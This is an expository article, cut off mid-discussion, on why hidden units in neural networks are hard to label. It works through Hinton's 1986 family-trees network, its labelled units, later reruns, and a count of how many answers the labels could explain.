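# Why hidden units in neural networks resist labels, and how far partial labels go

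## What is a hidden unit, and what counts as a label for one?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another over weighted connections. Input units hold the question, output units hold the answer, and the units between them are hidden units. A programmer decides what each input and output unit stands for. For example, one might stand for the word "dog" and another for a person named Colin. Hidden units instead get their roles through training, so anyone who wants to know those roles has to work them out afterwards.

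In 1986 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network to answer questions about two family trees. He could give a few of its hidden units everyday names, such as nationality or generation, but he left most of them unnamed. Researchers who study today's language models have the same difficulty with far more units. They want to know why so many hidden units are hard to label with a short description in words, and how much of a network's behaviour the available labels explain.

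*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defines a hidden unit as one whose actual or desired state the task does not specify. Perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, also had units between input and output, but these don't count as hidden because designers fixed their incoming connections by hand, so the units learned nothing.

### The arithmetic of one unit

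Two equations give the behaviour of every unit above the input layer in the network that Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained on the family trees:

x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

Hidden unit j first computes a weighted sum. Each unit i in the layer below produces a number y_i, the connection from i to j multiplies it by a weight w_ji, and unit j adds the results to get its total input x_j. The unit then applies the logistic function, which converts x_j to a number between 0 and 1, called the unit's activation.

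If three units feed into another unit, producing 1, 0.5 and 0 over connections with weights 2, −3 and 4, its total input is 2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.5 and its activation is about 0.62. Most units also have a bias, which is a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. A bias of −1 would lower the total to −0.5 and the activation to about 0.38. Totals of 5 and −5 give activations of about 0.993 and 0.007, so a unit is almost fully on or off when its total is far from zero.

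Gary Marcus's chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* notes that labels for what units stand for play no direct part in this arithmetic. They matter indirectly, because they govern how the programmer encodes the input. The network will tend to treat "cat" like "cab" if the input units stand for the word's sounds, and like "dog" if they stand for properties such as having four legs.

A procedure called back-propagation sets the weights, which start out small and random. The network computes its output for an example, and the procedure compares each output unit's activation y with the desired value d. The total error is half the sum of (y − d)² over all output units and examples. A hidden unit has no d, so the procedure works backwards from the units it feeds. It multiplies each of their error signals by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by y(1 − y), the slope of the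 logistic function at the hidden unit's current activation. The result measures how much the error would change if the hidden unit's total input changed slightly. Each incoming weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats, often over a thousand times. The random start matters because two hidden units with identical connections and weights would always receive identical corrections. Neither a person nor the procedure specifies what a hidden unit should represent, so it ends up with whatever role helped to reduce the output error from its starting weights.

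### A network whose hidden units are easy to label

Exclusive-or is the standard small task that needs hidden units. The output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network that connects the inputs directly to an ordinary output unit cannot do this with any choice of weights. *Multilayer Perceptrons* gives a solution with two hidden units. For simplicity, each unit turns fully on if its total input reaches 1 and otherwise stays off, instead of using the logistic function. The "both" hidden unit has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 from the inputs, so it turns on only when both are on. The "either" hidden unit has weights of 1 and 1, so it turns on when at least one input is on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from the "either" unit and −1 from the "both" unit.

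| Input 1 | Input 2 | "Both" unit (AND) | "Either" unit (OR) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The labels AND and OR describe these units exactly, but this is an easy case. A person set the weights by hand to compute those two functions. There are also only four possible inputs, so there are only sixteen ways to sort them into "on" and "off", and each has a short logical expression.

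Training can give a hidden unit a different function from the one a person would design. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, first described a network with direct connections from input to output and a single hidden unit that computes AND. They then trained a network of the same shape, and after 558 sweeps through the four patterns, its hidden unit came on only when neither input was on. That function is still easy to name, but a reader who knew the task perfectly and guessed "AND" would have been wrong about the trained unit.

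### Local codes and distributed representations

How easily hidden units can be labeled also depends on how the network spreads information over them. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart distinguish local codes, which use one unit for each item, from distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

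Local codes are much easier to read than distributed ones because each unit can be given a name. Hinton and colleagues warn people who build such networks by hand that naming every part can give a false sense of understanding if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions.

Distributed representations need fewer units than local ones, and they generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, training changes the chimpanzee unit's connections but not the gorilla unit's. If a distributed code gives the two animals overlapping patterns, the same training also changes the network's output for gorillas. This generalisation is sometimes mistaken but more often reasonable.

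A distributed representation can be easy to interpret. *Multilayer Perceptrons* describes a model of English verbs with 14 input units for the ways a syllable can begin, 6 for its middle and 18 for its end. The word "bid" turns on one unit in each group. These 38 units can encode 14 × 6 × 18 = 1,512 combinations, each of which would need its own unit in a local code. Every one of the 38 has a clear label because a programmer gave it one. Nobody assigns labels to hidden units in advance. Hinton's family network has a local code at its input, with one unit per person, so that any two people start out equally similar. Training then had to find its own distributed representation in the layer above, and an observer has to supply the labels for those units.

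### Three things a label can mean

Suppose an observer labels a unit "ripe apple". The label might mean that ripe apples activate the unit. It might also mean that the unit's activity affects later processing related to ripe apples, such as whether the system eats. Or it might mean that the unit stands for ripeness, in which case activity in front of an unripe apple would be an error. We don't need to distinguish these meanings for the AND unit above, because it comes on when both inputs are on, switches off the output in just that case, and has no rival account of what it stands for. For other units, a label can easily be right in one of these senses and wrong in another.

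A claim about what activates a unit can concern the unit's sensitivity or its specificity. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) call a response r sensitive to a property s if one can infer s from r, and specific to s if one can infer r from s. They write about brains, but their measures apply to any unit. Both measures use the mutual information I(s;r), the amount by which knowing either s or r reduces uncertainty about the other. Sensitivity is I(s;r) divided by H(s), the total uncertainty about the property, and specificity is I(s;r) divided by H(r), the total variability of the response. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

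The label "input 1 is on" is true whenever the AND unit is active. But if the four input combinations are equally frequent, the unit is off in half the cases where input 1 is on, and the label scores only about 0.31 for sensitivity and 0.38 for specificity. "Both inputs are on" scores 1 for both. Looking at a unit's strongest activations can therefore be persuasive but misleading, because a poor label can be true of all of them.

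The scores also depend on which inputs the observer tries. If the experiment uses a variety of apple whose red ones tend to be ripe and green ones unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend a variety that can be green when ripe, so that the two properties vary independently. Their example also includes a brain area that plays no part in processing ripeness and carries information about it only because activity spills over from elsewhere. The label "ripeness" would fairly describe what that area's activity tracks but misdescribe what it does.

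Language models contain real cases of this gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examines features from sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active items from a long learned list. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model activates strongly on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately while the model wrote had no steering effect, but turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The words that most activated a feature in layer 22 had no overlap with "hair", but at the right strength that feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl and her hair. In a sample of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly matched their input, those in the last third mostly matched their output, and few scored high on both. The output score counts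 only a push towards words on the feature's own list, so it misses the "primary" feature's effect on "school".

A feature's effect may vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared how the model's scores for possible next words shifted. Few features produced the same shift each time. The effects were especially varied for features involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, as expected if each prompt has a different word to copy. "Helps to copy" could be a good label for such a feature even though the feature isn't tied to any particular word.

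Neither of the other two alone answers the remaining question of what a unit stands for. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Its units developed receptive fields (the patterns of input that raise or lower their activation) much like those of neurons in the visual cortex that most researchers took for edge or bar detectors. Someone who saw only the receptive fields would probably have labeled the units "edge", even though the network used them to compute curvature. They concluded that interpreting a unit also requires examining its outgoing connections, its "projective field".

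Outgoing connections do not always settle what a unit stands for either. Many animals flee from a dark shape that grows larger. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, observe that the neural activity corresponds to the looming shape, while the content that would justify fleeing is danger. Under both interpretations, the activity has the same causes and effects. But when the shape is a harmless shadow, the activity is mistaken if it stands for danger and correct if it stands for a looming shape. To choose between these interpretations, we need some account of what the response is for, and so of what would count as an error. This makes "stands for" the most demanding of the three readings, and it is the one that a label most often suggests without evidence.

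### Listing the cases instead

Hinton wrote that one can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that its activity means a person is old. Each unit then corresponds to a division of the people into two sets. This avoids what Hinton called "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what "old" means. It also lets us judge a division without relying on English, by whether it helps to express the regularities of the domain. A unit that separates the old from the young is useful because one rule, that husbands and wives belong to the same generation, then covers many couples.

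Every unit has such a list, whether or not a word exists for what its members share. Another network of Rumelhart and colleagues shows how the list can be exact where a word is not. It has six input units, each on or off, and it learned to detect whether the pattern is symmetrical about its centre. Both of its hidden units stay off for the 8 symmetrical patterns, and exactly one comes on for each of the other 56. The two units have the same weights with opposite signs, so reversing a pattern swaps which one responds, and each responds to 28 patterns. A list of those 28 specifies exactly when the unit comes on, whereas "asymmetrical" is a good label only for the pair, because each unit stays off for half of the asymmetrical patterns.

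A hidden unit divides its inputs exactly into two sets only if we count it as simply on or off. Activations are numbers between 0 and 1, and Hinton conceded in a footnote that intermediate values produce borderline cases, so clear-cut sets are only a useful idealisation. In their 1985 report, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to pass eight patterns through three hidden units. One of these units ended fully on for three patterns, off for three, and at 0.5 for the remaining two, which belong to neither set. In the family network, the unit for generation encodes the middle generation by an intermediate activation, so describing it as a division into two would leave out one of the three generations it distinguishes.

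A list also covers less than a label, because it shows which of the tested inputs activate a unit but not what the unit changes downstream or what it stands for. In the family network, a list of people suits only the hidden units whose input is the person alone. Further up, a unit's input depends on both the person and the relationship, so the list would have to contain pairs of the two.

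## What did Hinton's family-relations network learn, and which units did he label?

Hinton built the family network to see whether a network could learn useful features of people when nothing in the input described them. Many earlier demonstrations that networks generalise sensibly had depended on the experimenter giving similar items similar patterns by hand. The family network was trained on three-part facts such as "Colin has-father James". It received the first person and the relationship, and had to produce the second person.

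### Two matching families

An equals sign in this table marks a marriage.

| Generation | English family | Italian family |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Christopher = Penelope, Andrew = Christine | Roberto = Maria, Pierro = Francesca |
| Middle | Margaret = Arthur, Victoria = James, Jennifer = Charles | Gina = Emilio, Lucia = Marco, Angela = Tomaso |
| Youngest | Colin, Charlotte | Alfonso, Sophia |

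Arthur and Victoria are the children of Christopher and Penelope. James and Jennifer are the children of Andrew and Christine. Victoria and James are the parents of Colin and Charlotte. Margaret and Charles married into the family. The Italian family has the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Victoria's is Lucia, and Arthur's is Emilio.

The 12 relationships are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. With 24 people, there are 288 possible questions. Of these, 104 have an answer, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Kinship* (1990), a public version of the data. For example, Christopher has no father in the tree, and Colin has no wife. Hinton used only the questions that have answers.

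Some later accounts, including Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, give 112 facts instead of 104 for the same trees and relationships. Both figures are right, because 104 is the number of questions, each pairing a person with a relationship, and 112 is the number of triples of person, relationship and person. In each family, "father", "mother", "son" and "daughter" give six questions each, "husband" and "wife" five, "nephew" and "niece" four, "brother" and "sister" three, and "uncle" and "aunt" two. That makes 52 questions per family and 104 in all. Colin and Charlotte each have two uncles, Arthur and Charles, and two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, and the same is true of their Italian counterparts. These eight questions therefore have two answers each, which adds eight more triples.

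Each of the 104 cases the 1986 network learned was a question, which could have more than one answer. For Colin's aunts, the network had to turn on the output units for Margaret and Jennifer together. Rumelhart and colleagues call these cases "triples", which makes the two totals seem contradictory.

### The layers

The network has 36 input units, one for each of 24 people and 12 relationships, and a question turns on one of each kind. The person inputs feed six hidden units, called person units here, and the relationship inputs feed six more, called relationship units. All 12 feed a central layer of 12 hidden units, which feeds six hidden units just below the output. Those six feed 24 output units, one per person. Each unit connects to every unit in the group it feeds, which makes 576 connections. Hinton called the choice of layers "somewhat arbitrary" and wanted only to show that at least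 one arrangement worked.

Six person units are too few for a local code, which would need one unit for each of the 24 people. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, describes them as a narrow bottleneck that forces the network to represent each person by a pattern of activity. Six on-off units have 64 combinations, so arbitrary patterns would be enough to tell the people apart. But to answer questions it has never seen, the network needs similar patterns for people who have similar roles in the family tree.

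Hinton expected the network to store its facts as micro-inferences, small rules that derive a feature of the answer from features of the question. One such rule is that husbands and wives belong to the same generation. To apply it, a unit turns on whenever the person is old and the relationship is one like "husband", and then activates the feature "old" in the representation of the answer. Hinton compared finding good features to the work of a scientist, who has to group very different-looking substances under terms such as "acid" or "salt" before any general law can apply to them.

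Because of this design, the network also represents Colin in two places. The person units represent him when the question is about him, and the six units below the output represent him when he is the answer. A label for a person unit therefore applies only to the person in the question. If that unit encodes generation, a different unit or group of units must encode the answer's generation.

### Training, with weights meant to be read

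Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions, starting with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3. In each sweep, the procedure added up the corrections from all 100 questions, then changed every weight once. Part of each change carried over into the next, so repeated changes in the same direction grew larger. An output unit counted as fully on if its activation was above 0.8 and fully off if it was below 0.2, because the logistic function reaches exactly 1 or 0 only with an infinite total input.

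The error became negligible after 573 sweeps. To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton trained the network whose weights he published for 1,500 sweeps and added weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change. Over 1,500 sweeps, a weight that received no corrections would fall to about 5% of its starting size. A weight that helps to reduce the error keeps receiving corrections and settles at the size where they balance the decay, so its final size indicates how useful it is. Hinton labelled units in a network he had deliberately trained to be readable, although decay can also split one role between two units.

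After training, the network answered all 100 questions correctly. Every output unit that should have been on was above 0.8, and every other output unit was below 0.2.

### The four questions held back

Hinton ran the procedure twice, from different random starting weights, and tested each network on the four remaining questions. One network answered all four correctly and the other answered three. An answer counted as correct only if the activation was above 0.5 for the right person and below 0.5 for everyone else. The computer scientist Quinlan, who used the same task in 1990, noted that a correct answer is extremely unlikely to happen by chance, because all 24 output units have to be right. The gap in activation between the right and wrong people was narrower than it had been for the training questions.

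To answer an unseen question, a network needs more than a record of which people go together. Suppose the training set leaves out the question of who Victoria's brother is. The answer is Arthur, and no other relationship leads from Victoria to him, so her input unit never occurs with Arthur as the answer. It does occur with Christopher, Penelope, James, Colin and Charlotte, so a method that relied on direct correlations between input and output units would learn to avoid the right answer. The network can do better if it represents Victoria much as it represents Lucia, whose brother it has learned is Emilio. The steps that lead from Lucia to Emilio then lead from Victoria to Arthur, because the person in the question is English.

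Hinton's figure of the four test cases fits this explanation. In each case, the network also slightly activated the output unit for the correct person's counterpart in the other family.

The score of seven out of eight comes from a small sample, and accounts of it vary. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only success on all four questions, while Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky give the score as about three quarters in *Learning to predict the next word*, the slides for a later lecture. Paccanaro and Hinton add that the 1986 network had trouble generalising when many triples were missing from its training set. Quinlan's own program, FOIL, learns explicit logical rules that define one relationship in terms of others. It answered 78 of 80 test questions correctly over 20 random divisions of the data, so on this task a method with fully labelled parts did at least as well as Hinton's network, whose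 parts were mostly unlabelled.

Hinton concluded from the test that the structure in the network agrees with the structure people see in the families. The test supports this for the network as a whole, but it cannot show which unit represents which part of the structure, so he looked at the weights to find out.

### Nationality, generation and branch

Hinton published a picture of the 24 weights into each of the six person units, which he called the units' receptive fields. White rectangles show positive weights, black rectangles show negative weights, and larger rectangles show larger weights. The English people are in one row, with their Italian counterparts directly below. He labeled three of the six units.

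Unit 1 encodes nationality, and its weights differ mainly between the English and the Italians. Everyone in these trees has the same nationality as their relatives, so knowing a person's nationality rules out half of the possible answers. Most of the other person units do not encode nationality, so Victoria and Lucia have very similar patterns, and the network can use much the same rules for both families.

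**Unit 2: generation.** This unit's activation is at one extreme for the oldest generation, at the other for the youngest, and in between for the middle one. Generation helps because each relationship spans a fixed number of generations. A father is one generation up, a wife is in the same generation and a niece is one down. The training data doesn't include anyone's generation or the number of generations. Hinton calls this feature "age" in the text of his 1989 review and "generation" beside the picture. The trees contain no ages, so nothing in the task favours either name.

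Hinton labeled unit 6 as the branch of the family. Arthur and James are both English and both in the middle generation, so units 1 and 2 do not distinguish them. But Arthur's father is Christopher and James's father is Andrew, so the network must represent the two men differently, and their branch of the family is one way to do that. This label is less clear-cut than the other two. Margaret and Charles belong to their branches only by marriage, and Colin and Charlotte descend from both branches, so we can't work out from the label alone how the unit should respond to Colin and Charlotte.

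The 1989 review assigns the branch role to unit 4, while both 1986 papers assign it to unit 6. The review describes the same trees, the same split into 100 training and four test questions, and the same roles for units 1 and 2. Units 4 and 6 are therefore most likely the same unit numbered differently, so the review does not add another labeled unit.

### A unit for the sex of the answer

Hinton also published the weights into the six relationship units. He described one unit as entirely devoted to predicting the sex of the second person. Each of the 12 relationships determines that sex, since a father, husband, son, uncle, brother or nephew is male and the other six are female. A unit can therefore capture the distinction by responding to one group of six inputs and not the other.

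None of the person units encodes sex. This surprised Hinton at first, but he thought it was probably due to the relationships he had used. The relationship already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question is redundant.

The trees support this explanation. Christopher and Penelope have the same son and daughter. The only other questions about them concern Christopher's wife and Penelope's husband, and there are none about Christopher's husband or Penelope's wife. The network could therefore represent both people by the same pattern and still answer every question about them correctly. The same is true of Colin and Charlotte, who share their parents, uncles and aunts. Colin's only other question is about his sister, and Charlotte's is about her brother.

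A relationship such as "spouse" would have changed this, as Hinton pointed out. "Christopher has-spouse" and "Penelope has-spouse" need different answers, so the network would have been under more pressure to represent the sex of the person in the question. Most people would mention a relative's sex early in a description, so someone guessing the units' roles from general knowledge of families would probably have looked for it. But whether that information was useful in a person unit depended on which 12 relationship words Hinton chose.

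He had also removed other hints on purpose. In the real world, a feature such as "male" goes with visible properties like size and hairiness, which could help a learner discover it. The input units encoded no such properties, so the network could discover a feature only through its effect on the answers.

### Four labels for thirty units

| Group of hidden units | Units | Units whose incoming weights Hinton showed | Units with a label |
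|---|---|---|---|
| Person units | 6 | 6 | 3: nationality, generation, branch |
| Relationship units | 6 | 6 | 1: sex of the answer |
| Central layer | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Units below the output | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 4 |

Hinton gave roles to 4 of the 30 hidden units, or 13%. He published the weights of 8 others without naming their roles, so he labeled one third of the units whose weights he showed. He published no weights for the remaining 18, so his papers give no way to judge whether those units were readable. He didn't try to label every unit because he wanted to show that training can find sensible features, and a few clear examples were enough for that.

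The central layer is the most important gap in the labels, because this is where person and relationship first come together and where the micro-inferences should be. The 1989 review gives two examples of these: the father of a middle-aged person is old, and the father of an Italian is Italian. Hinton and colleagues give another in their lecture slides. If the person is in generation 3 and the relationship requires an answer one generation up, then the answer is in generation 2. These rules describe what the central layer as a whole needs to do, but none of these works matches a rule to a particular unit. The 1986 papers do show the activity of every unit for one question, about Colin's aunts, but one question is far too little evidence to identify a unit's role.

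Hinton assigned the four labels by looking at the weights. He did not measure how well each label fitted or switch off a unit to see which answers changed. There is some indirect evidence that the labeled units matter, because weight decay would have shrunk their large weights if those weights had done nothing to reduce the error. But this doesn't show which answers depended on the units.

### Why person units are the easiest to label

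Every question turns on exactly one person input. In the weighted sum that gives a person unit its total input, all the terms except one are therefore zero. If w_p is the weight from person p and b is the unit's bias, its activation for that person is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_p + b)))

The 24 weights and the bias determine the unit's response to every input it can receive in the task, so a label can be checked against all of them. Suppose a unit has no bias and its weights are 4 for the oldest generation, 0 for the middle one and −4 for the youngest. Its activations will be about 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02. A relationship unit can be checked the same way, using its 12 weights and bias.

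Central units are harder to interpret. Each has only 12 incoming weights, but these come from other hidden units, eight of which have no label. We learn little from a large weight from person unit 3 unless we know what person unit 3 encodes. A full list of a central unit's activations also has 104 entries, one per question, instead of 24. A computer could easily produce that list for the family network, but not for a language model, because there are far too many possible texts.

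Hinton labeled only three of the six person units, even though the published weights account for nearly everything about them. A lack of data therefore can't explain why he left the other three unlabeled.

### Two recent reruns

The published labels describe the weights of one trained network. Two informal reruns raise the question of whether another network of this kind would divide the task among its units in the same way.

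The first comes from the Sutro Group, which aims to repeat well-known early experiments as a baseline for studying how much data such programs move inside a computer (*Schmidhuber Problems*). In *Family trees / kinship task*, the group trained a network with the same layer sizes as Hinton's and examined its six person units, numbered 0 to 5. Units 0, 1 and 4 separate the English from the Italians. Unit 2 is strongly positive for the youngest generation and negative for the grandparents, and unit 3 does the reverse. Units 1, 4 and 5 distinguish the branches of the family.

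All three of Hinton's person features are present, and every unit responds to at least one of them. But each feature is spread over two or three units, and units 1 and 4 respond to both nationality and branch, so "nationality" would be only a partial label for either one. The group also looked at weighted combinations of all six units. The combination that varied most across people separated the nationalities, and the next one separated the generations.

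This network answered all its training questions and three of four test questions correctly. Its one mistake was giving Maria instead of Francesca as Gina's mother. Maria has the right nationality, generation and sex but belongs to the wrong branch of the family. This run was one of the better ones. Over ten random starts, the networks averaged 1.9 correct test answers out of 4, even though the test was easier than Hinton's. It counted an answer as correct if the most active output unit was a valid one. Only six of the ten networks learned all their training questions, whereas Rumelhart and colleagues had written that their networks very rarely got stuck in poor solutions.

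Differences in method could explain some of this. The Sutro Group's hidden units use the tanh function, which ranges from −1 to 1, instead of the logistic function. Its network's outputs sum to 1, and training uses a different error measure, cross-entropy, and no weight decay. The family tree is different too, because Colin and Charlotte are the children of Arthur and Margaret, and Margaret is the daughter of Andrew and Christine. The group trained on 96 of that tree's 100 questions. The group also compares its average with a score of 2 out of 4 for Hinton, but he reported 4 and 3.

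The group made some of these changes because networks with logistic hidden units failed to learn in its trials, and it did not explain why Hinton's method had worked. The rerun did not test his original method directly, although his paper gives the step sizes, the starting range of the weights and the rate of decay needed to do so.

A programmer who goes by jerryy33 published the second rerun. In the code notes for *Learning by back-propagating*, jerryy33 reports units for nationality and noisier units for generation, but mentions none for branch. jerryy33 also found some of the weights "not interpretable" and says some units responded to several concepts. The notes include neither a test score nor the training settings, so they give no basis for treating the result as a faithful replication.

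We can't tell from either rerun why its units were harder to label than Hinton's. The Sutro Group changed the units, the measure of error, the tree and the weight decay at once, and any of these could have affected how the features were spread. The group's network shows that training can spread each of the three features over more than one person unit. So although a single unit encoded generation in Hinton's network, another network could answer the same kind of questions with generation spread over two units.

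## How many of the network's answers could the labels account for?

Hinton did not measure how many answers his labels explain, but the family trees are small enough to work out the maximum. This calculation assumes a reader who has both trees on paper and knows that every question has an answer. For each question, the reader learns the relationship and the nationality, generation and branch of the person in the question, but not the person's name. The labels are sufficient if only one answer fits. Where two people are correct, as with Colin's aunts, the reader must be able to name exactly those two.

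The three labels are enough to answer 96 of the 104 questions. This is an upper bound on how many of the network's answers they can explain, not a measurement of the trained network.

### One question in full

The labels sort each family into five groups. These are the English ones:

| Generation | Christopher's branch | Andrew's branch |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Christopher, Penelope | Andrew, Christine |
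| Middle | Arthur, his wife Margaret, Victoria | James, Jennifer, her husband Charles |
| Youngest | Colin, Charlotte | Colin, Charlotte |

Victoria and James are a couple, but each is counted in the branch they were born into. Their children, Colin and Charlotte, descend from both branches and form a single group. Margaret and Charles are counted in the branches they married into.

Suppose the network is asked who James's mother is. The word "mother" leaves six possible answers: Penelope, Christine and Victoria in the English family, and Maria, Francesca and Lucia in the Italian one. James's nationality rules out the three Italians. His generation rules out Victoria, whose children are in the youngest generation. His branch then rules out Penelope, which leaves Christine. The reader still can't tell whether the question was about James or Jennifer, but they have the same mother.

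### The count

This table gives the number of questions the reader can settle in both families together, as the labels come in one at a time.

| Relationship | Questions | Nationality | Plus generation | Plus branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father, mother | 24 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Husband, wife | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Son, daughter | 24 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Uncle, aunt | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Brother, sister | 12 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
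| Nephew, niece | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 104 | 24 | 44 | 96 |

The relationship alone never determines the answer, because every English answer has an Italian counterpart. Adding nationality is enough for nephews and nieces, because everyone in the English family who has a nephew has the same one, Colin. It is also enough for uncles and aunts, because only Colin and Charlotte have any, and they both have the same ones.

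How useful a label looks depends on the order in which the labels are added. Branch looks the most useful when it comes last, because it adds 52 questions. If it came second, nationality and branch would settle 60 questions (counting Colin and Charlotte as belonging to both branches), and generation would then add 36. Generation and branch settle no questions without nationality.

Four of the eight unsettled questions are about the husband of Victoria or Margaret, or the wife of James or Charles. The other four are the same questions about their Italian counterparts, Lucia, Gina, Marco and Tomaso. Victoria and Margaret have the same three labels, but Victoria's husband is James and Margaret's is Arthur, so the reader can only guess between the two men. Knowing who had married into the family would be enough to separate each pair.

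Hinton's network did better on the same questions. It correctly answered all 100 training questions and at least three of the four test questions, so it got at most one of these eight wrong. In at least three of the four pairs, then, it gave the right answer for both people, which it couldn't have done if its person units had responded identically to the two. Those units must therefore have carried some information that the three labels leave out. It might have been in the three unlabelled units, or in small differences within the labelled ones, such as a slightly higher activation for Margaret than for Victoria. The limit of 96 correct answers therefore applies to the labels, and the labelled units may have carried enough information for more.

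### What the reader gets for free

The count favors the labels in two ways. First, it assumes the reader knows that every question has an answer. For example, if someone in the middle generation of Christopher's branch has a brother, that person can only be Victoria. If the reader had to allow for questions with no answer, the labels would determine only 32 of the 104. They would no longer determine who Arthur's father is, because Margaret has the same labels as Arthur but no father in the tree.

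Hinton trained his network only on questions with answers, so the network could benefit from the same assumption. But Paccanaro and Hinton later argued that a proper test should include every combination of person and relationship, because in real use nobody knows in advance which questions have answers.

The reader also gets the relationship in full, although Hinton labelled only one of the six relationship units, the one for the sex of the answer. If the reader knew only that sex and the person's three labels, the number of settled questions would fall from 96 to zero. For example, for an English person in the middle generation of Andrew's branch, a female answer could be Christine, Victoria, Jennifer or Charlotte. The reader could still get 48 questions right by always guessing the most common answer for the group.

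The labels would settle many more questions, 68 in all, if the reader also knew how many generations up or down the relationship leads. Hinton did not identify a unit that encodes this, but his five unlabelled relationship units must have encoded something besides sex, because the network could tell "mother" from "wife".

### From features to an answer

The reader finds each answer by looking at the trees. The network has no trees to look at, so it has to compute the answer from the features, and Hinton proposed that it does so with micro-inferences, small rules that derive features of the answer from features of the question. Four such rules would be enough to find James's mother:

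- He is English, so she is English.
- He is in the middle generation and a mother is one generation up, so she is in the oldest.
- He is in Andrew's branch by birth, so she is in Andrew's branch.
- The relationship is "mother", so she is female.

Christine is the only person with all four features. None of the rules mentions James, and each one also helps with other questions. This is why Hinton thought it more efficient to give a unit to a micro-inference than to a single fact. The central layer has only 12 units for 104 questions, so it could not have one unit per question anyway.

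Micro-inferences would also explain how the network generalises. In Hinton's example, a network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old. When asked about Jane's husband, it will predict that he is old too, even though its training included no facts about her marriage. This works only if Jane's pattern includes the feature that the rule uses, so it would fail if her pattern were random.

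Hinton introduced the idea with a sketch of a simpler network and did not match any rule to a unit in the network he trained. That network's good generalisation is consistent with the idea, but also with each rule being spread over several central units, or with a central unit taking part in several rules.

Even a full set of micro-inferences about the named features could not account for every answer. Victoria and Margaret are both English women in the middle generation of Christopher's branch, so nationality, generation, branch and sex cannot distinguish them. Those features cannot distinguish James from Charles either. At least one of these four people or their Italian counterparts is among the correct answers to 36 of the 104 questions. To answer "Who is Colin's father?", for example, the network has to turn on James and keep Charles off, and a rule that infers only those four features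 cannot do this.

Hinton also saw a limit to the comparison between the network's rules and scientific laws. He wrote that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory of very many statistical "laws" if they needed heavy computation to work out its predictions. A complete list of a network's micro-inferences could be accurate and still be unsatisfying for this reason.

### An experiment that would measure the labels

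Finding out how much the labels explain in a real network would require intervening on its units. Hinton's papers don't give enough of the weights to do this with the original network, so the first step is to train a new one. Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, replicated the network and needed closer to 15,000 sweeps through the training questions, compared with the 1,500 Hinton reported. Blank notes that Melz had already concluded from a replication that the published figure was probably too low by a factor of ten.

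The experimenter would then label the new network's person units from scratch, because training might assign the features to different units or spread them across several. Each labelled unit also needs an idealised value, which is the activation it would have if it encoded only what its label describes. For a nationality unit, this could be its average activation for the English people when the person is English, and its average for the Italians when the person is Italian. A generation unit would have three such values.

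Three tests on all 104 questions would separate the possible results:

| Labelled person units | Unlabelled person units | What the errors measure |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised values | Unchanged | Useful information in the labelled units that their labels miss |
| Unchanged | Fixed at their average activations | How much the answers depend on the unlabelled units |
| Idealised values | Fixed at their average activations | How far the labels go by themselves |

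If the labels are nationality, generation and branch, the network can get at most 100 questions right in the last test. Victoria and Margaret would produce identical patterns in the person units, so the network would give both the same husband, and at least one answer would be wrong. Each of the other three pairs would also produce at least one wrong answer. A score near 100 would mean that the later layers can work almost entirely from the labelled features, while a much lower score would mean that they rely on details the labels omit, even though a reader with the trees could do without them.

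Some errors could occur only because fixing a unit at its average gives the central layer a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen units would be a useful comparison. The experimenter should also repeat the tests on networks with different starting weights, since one network might happen to have units that are unusually easy to label. The relationship units would need separate tests. None of this would show how the central layer combines the features, because all three tests leave its units and weights unchanged.

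### Complete descriptions of the task

Other methods describe the family task far more completely than Hinton's four labels do. Quinlan (1990) writes in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* that FOIL, a program that learns logical rules, began as an attempt to apply an older rule-learning technique to Hinton's task. For each question in the training set, Quinlan gave FOIL 24 pairs, one for each person who might be the answer, marked correct or incorrect. FOIL then built rules for one relationship at a time, adding conditions to each rule until it excluded the incorrect pairs. Each run took about 11 seconds on a 1990 workstation.

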